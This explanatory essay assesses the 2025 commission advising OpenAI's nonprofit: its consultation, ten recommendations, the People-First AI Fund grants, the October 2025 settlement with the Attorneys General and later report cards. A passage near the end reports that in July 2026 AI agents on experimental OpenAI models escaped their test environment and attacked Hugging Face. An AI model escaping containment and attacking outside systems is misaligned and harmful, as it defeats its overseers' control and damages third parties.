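The commission's report is dated 16 July 2025, 92 days after OpenAI named the members. In a cover letter headed The Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025), they told the board they had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. They held seven community listening sessions, formally requested written input, and spoke to some people individually.

The report's closing list of participating organisations has about 150 entries, a few of them repeated, so the figure of 100 organisations is believable. The members published no such list for the 500 people. They wrote that the organisations represent more than 7 million Americans, a figure that presumably includes everyone those groups serve or have as members.

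The report quotes people from sessions in the Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles, southern California and the rural north, and from sessions with the San Francisco Foundation and an interfaith council. Nearly all the organisations on the list work in California; the exceptions include the Clinton Foundation and Zip Code Wilmington, a coding school in Delaware. The members acknowledged that AI affects the whole world and said they had begun where they had the strongest ties.

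Some of what the commission heard clearly influenced its advice. Someone at the rural session asked whether part of the money made from people's data could go back to them. The commission then suggested that the nonprofit test an "AI dividend" in a rural or tribal area where people had lost jobs to automation, and support data trusts that residents would govern.

### Independence in practice

Daniel Zingale told the Associated Press that the members decided early on to have no contact with Sam Altman so they would stay independent, according to Newsday. They also wrote that they had initiated every engagement themselves, "on our terms".

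The commission's members were much closer to OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI gave them "unfettered access" to the most senior ones. They told the board that, after considerable time with OpenAI's people, they trusted that its commitment to the mission "runs deep". But they cited no contracts, board minutes or safety tests to support this. The researchers' sincerity is a good sign, but researchers don't decide what the company does when its mission conflicts with its revenue.

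The participants included the Dolores Huerta Foundation and The California Endowment, which had ties to commission members, and several of OpenAI's strongest critics. One critic was LatinoProsperity, whose head, Orson Aguilar, had dismissed the commission as a distraction in an April Associated Press story. Others were the San Francisco Foundation, TechEquity and two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), where Tyler Whitmer works.

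The members put several of the invited critics' concerns into their report, including the valuation of charitable assets, which OpenAI had not asked them to consider. This is better evidence of independence than their decision to avoid Altman or the invitations themselves, since inviting critics can be a way of looking open without changing anything.

The members also reported that some communities were sceptical of the process because researchers had exploited them in the past and institutions had consulted them only for show. Participants added that consultation often comes after the important decisions. OpenAI's board had done something similar on 5 May, when it announced who would control the business while the commission was still gathering views.

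### The ten recommendations

The members grouped their recommendations under three headings.

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Anchor the mission | 1. Adopt a binding charter that puts people first<br>2. Match investments and ownership to the mission, and value assets fairly<br>3. Make governance independent and legally accountable |
| Invest in the "people sector" | 4. Fund everyday systems such as education, health care and housing<br>5. Start an emergency fund for struggling community organisations<br>6. Help people understand AI and influence its use<br>7. Reform grantmaking, with long-term funding and term limits for staff who award grants |
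| Operate as a civic platform | 8. Combine steady grants with open calls for new ideas<br>9. Keep money and staff ready for sudden needs<br>10. Give communities a lasting say, and show how their views change decisions |

Much of this advice is too vague to check. The members asked for a "substantial" emergency fund, for example, but did not suggest an amount. A few ideas are more precise, such as a written commitment that the nonprofit's executive leadership will remain human. Zingale told the Associated Press that this was a serious proposal and "a sign of the times".

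### Advice that went beyond philanthropy

The members wanted directors whose highest loyalty was to the nonprofit's mission, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and protection from interference by the for-profit business. They also wanted the company to guarantee the nonprofit enough money to run its own programmes permanently. But they did not ask for the nonprofit and the company to have different directors, the most obvious way to make the nonprofit's board independent, so OpenAI could claim to have followed this advice while keeping nearly the same people on both boards.

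The commission called for a "fair valuation" of any charitable assets the nonprofit received or governed, with transparent accounting. One of its arguments was that much of OpenAI's value came from the public's data, labour and culture. It did not propose a figure, a method or an independent valuer, so its request was much weaker than the April petitioners' demand.

The members were clearer about the Attorneys General, whose oversight they wanted to continue after the restructuring. They described OpenAI as the only major AI organisation structurally accountable to those two officials and called this accountability a public asset. OpenAI was still seeking the officials' consent in July, so the members were asking the board to welcome oversight that it had good reason to find inconvenient.

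The members also said the nonprofit should pay for independent safety research and for "adversarial testing", in which outsiders try to make AI systems fail or cause harm. They suggested, for example, a centre where civil society groups would do this testing. They wrote that OpenAI should resist commercial pressure to respond too weakly to harm. This advice was valuable because OpenAI had left safety out of their task. But it was one of ten funding priorities in the middle of the report, and none of the ten final recommendations mentions safety research by name.

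### The board's reply and the People-First AI Fund

In its July statement, published by OpenAI, the board described contributions from the people the commission had consulted as "valuable input". The board promised to keep listening and to run a nonprofit that responds to communities. It did not accept or reject any recommendation in the statement.

The People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI started later in 2025 with $50 million, is the clearest sign that the commission's advice had some effect. Its name repeats a phrase from the title of the commission's report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the nonprofit announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 organisations on 3 December 2025. The grants averaged about $195,000 and appear to have used most of the initial $50 million.

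On 1 October 2026, the nonprofit awarded a second round of grants, giving $50 million to 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces the awards. The grants went to community services, arts groups and local journalism, all of which the commission had wanted OpenAI to support. One recipient, JustFix, is exploring AI tools to help renters deal with eviction, which is almost the same as an example the commission had given.

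Recipients can also spend the grants as they choose, which fits the commission's view that funders should trust the groups they support. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, which partly answers the early worry that the philanthropy would create customers for OpenAI.

The fund differs from the commission's advice in other ways. The members had proposed emergency money to keep community organisations running while other funders withdrew, but the 2026 fund selected groups exploring AI. They had also asked for long-term funding, but few of the 2026 recipients had received money from the first round.

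The commission probably influenced the fund's name and its focus on community groups. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have made similar grants anyway. Its charity expected billions of dollars and had critics throughout California's nonprofit sector, so it had other reasons to start with popular local causes.

### Where the larger sums are going

The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 gave the nonprofit a stake worth about $130 billion and a new name, the OpenAI Foundation. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says the nonprofit's $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience built on the People-First AI Fund and "the recommendations of the Nonprofit Commission".

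That is OpenAI's most direct credit to the commission, but it overstates the commission's influence. The members' three main priorities were economic opportunity, public understanding of AI and a more democratic kind of philanthropy. They mentioned health and science several times, but never as the main use of the money. The two rounds of the People-First AI Fund total $100 million, or 0.4% of the $25 billion.

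The AI resilience programme arguably follows the commission's advice on safety more closely. Taylor described it as support for "practical technical solutions", which could include independent testing of AI systems but does not have to. Its head, Wojciech Zaremba, knows the subject well, but he is one of OpenAI's founders, so his appointment does little to make the programme independent of the company.

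By September 2026 the nonprofit had also chosen jobs and the economic effects of AI as an area for grants, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter to the Attorneys General. This choice is closer to the commission's first priority, but concern about AI and jobs had become so common that the nonprofit could have made it without any advice.

The nonprofit has been slow to spend relative to the size of its stake. Its 2025 grants of about $41 million, which the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026, were about 0.025% of the stake's year-end value of $167 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair for 2025, because the nonprofit had held its new shares for only two months and had to turn them into cash before it could spend their value.

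In March 2026 the nonprofit made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this was less than 1% of a stake then worth nearly $200 billion, while private foundations must pay out about 5% a year. For the nonprofit, 5% would be roughly $10 billion. The UCLA scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule does not apply to it because it still qualifies as a public charity. Even so, the commission had asked for speed, and $1 billion is a cautious start for a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon.

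The proposal for human leadership remains untested. In September 2026 the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI made 20 commitments to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who agreed in return not to oppose the recapitalization. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. Several of the commitments resemble recommendations the commission had made three months earlier.

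The campaign checked all 20 in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from later that autumn, adds that the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board on 9 September. He and Zico Kolter are the only ones of the nonprofit's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

| The commission's advice | OpenAI's commitment | Position in autumn 2026 |
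|---|---|---|
| Directors loyal to the mission first | At least one nonprofit-only director besides Kolter within a year | Met, with two of 11 directors |
| Guaranteed resources from the company | Free staff and services for the nonprofit | No publicly known staff for overseeing the company |
| Fair valuation of assets | None | Critics still want an independent valuation |
| Continuing oversight by the Attorneys General | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of certain major changes | Nothing published about the meetings |
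| Public reports on the mission | A report from the company at least once a year | None by September |
| Resistance to commercial pressure on safety | Company directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and a nonprofit committee can stop releases | The committee had formally delayed two models |

The commission probably did not cause these commitments. Delaware's review began before the commission existed, and the California Department of Justice attributed the concessions to its own investigation and "extensive negotiations". Taylor mentioned the commission when he described the nonprofit's grants, but he credited discussions with the Attorneys General for changes to the restructuring.

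The similarities may have arisen because LASST, Encode AI and the San Francisco Foundation all gave the commission their views while also pressing the Attorneys General directly. The commission's support might have made those demands look more moderate, since OpenAI had chosen the commissioners. There is no direct evidence that either Attorney General relied on the commission's advice.

The advice and the outcome differ most on valuation. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that the San Francisco Foundation (SFF) helps lead, praised Bonta for listening but still worried about how OpenAI had valued the charity's assets, according to SFF's *News Round-Up*. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked him to commission an independent valuation before the company sold shares to the public. The nonprofit's stake has risen in value since October 2025, but this does not show that the nonprofit received a fair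 share for what it gave up.

The overlap between the boards is the other main complaint. Nine people are supposed to supervise a company that they also direct. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the nonprofit's governance has alarmed charity leaders more than anything else about it. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement, when Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Those stakes do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but the commission wanted strong rules for this kind of conflict. OpenAI has not published the details of its policy on such conflicts.

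The safety commitments faced a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the nonprofit's safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The lack of known oversight staff matters because the committee's members are part-time directors.

In November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company over the attack. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The lawsuit shows that his scrutiny has continued, as the commission wanted. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which he could also use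 against a company not controlled by a charity.

### A report card after one year

The members asked for a public report card on the AI industry to be published a year after their report. They wanted independent authors to judge OpenAI alongside its competitors, and suggested checking whether the nonprofit had adopted the new charter, paid for community institutions, shared power with communities and changed how it made grants.

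By those measures, the nonprofit has made some progress with grants, funding community institutions and giving them freedom in how they spend the money. It has made little visible progress on sharing power, and has not announced a new charter or a community body with authority over its decisions.

No known assessment covers the whole industry in the way the members described. The closest are two reviews of OpenAI alone, both based mainly on the 2025 settlement. Whitmer and four colleagues from LASST and Encode AI wrote the September review for Not For Private Gain. They found OpenAI compliant with five of its 20 commitments and presumed it compliant with another eight. They considered three potentially broken, including the one on safety decisions, and rated the other four partly met, uncertain or too early to judge.

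The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and criticised the company for closing four safety teams over about two years. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition almost certainly published the report, which describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own and quotes a passage that nearly matches the coalition's summary of the letter it sent him that month.

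Both groups had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, and people from both had contributed to the commission's consultation. They know the subject well but are not the neutral judges the members had in mind. The September review is the more useful of the two because it separates what could be confirmed from what had to be presumed, although Christiano's appointment has since made its finding on the second nonprofit-only director out of date.
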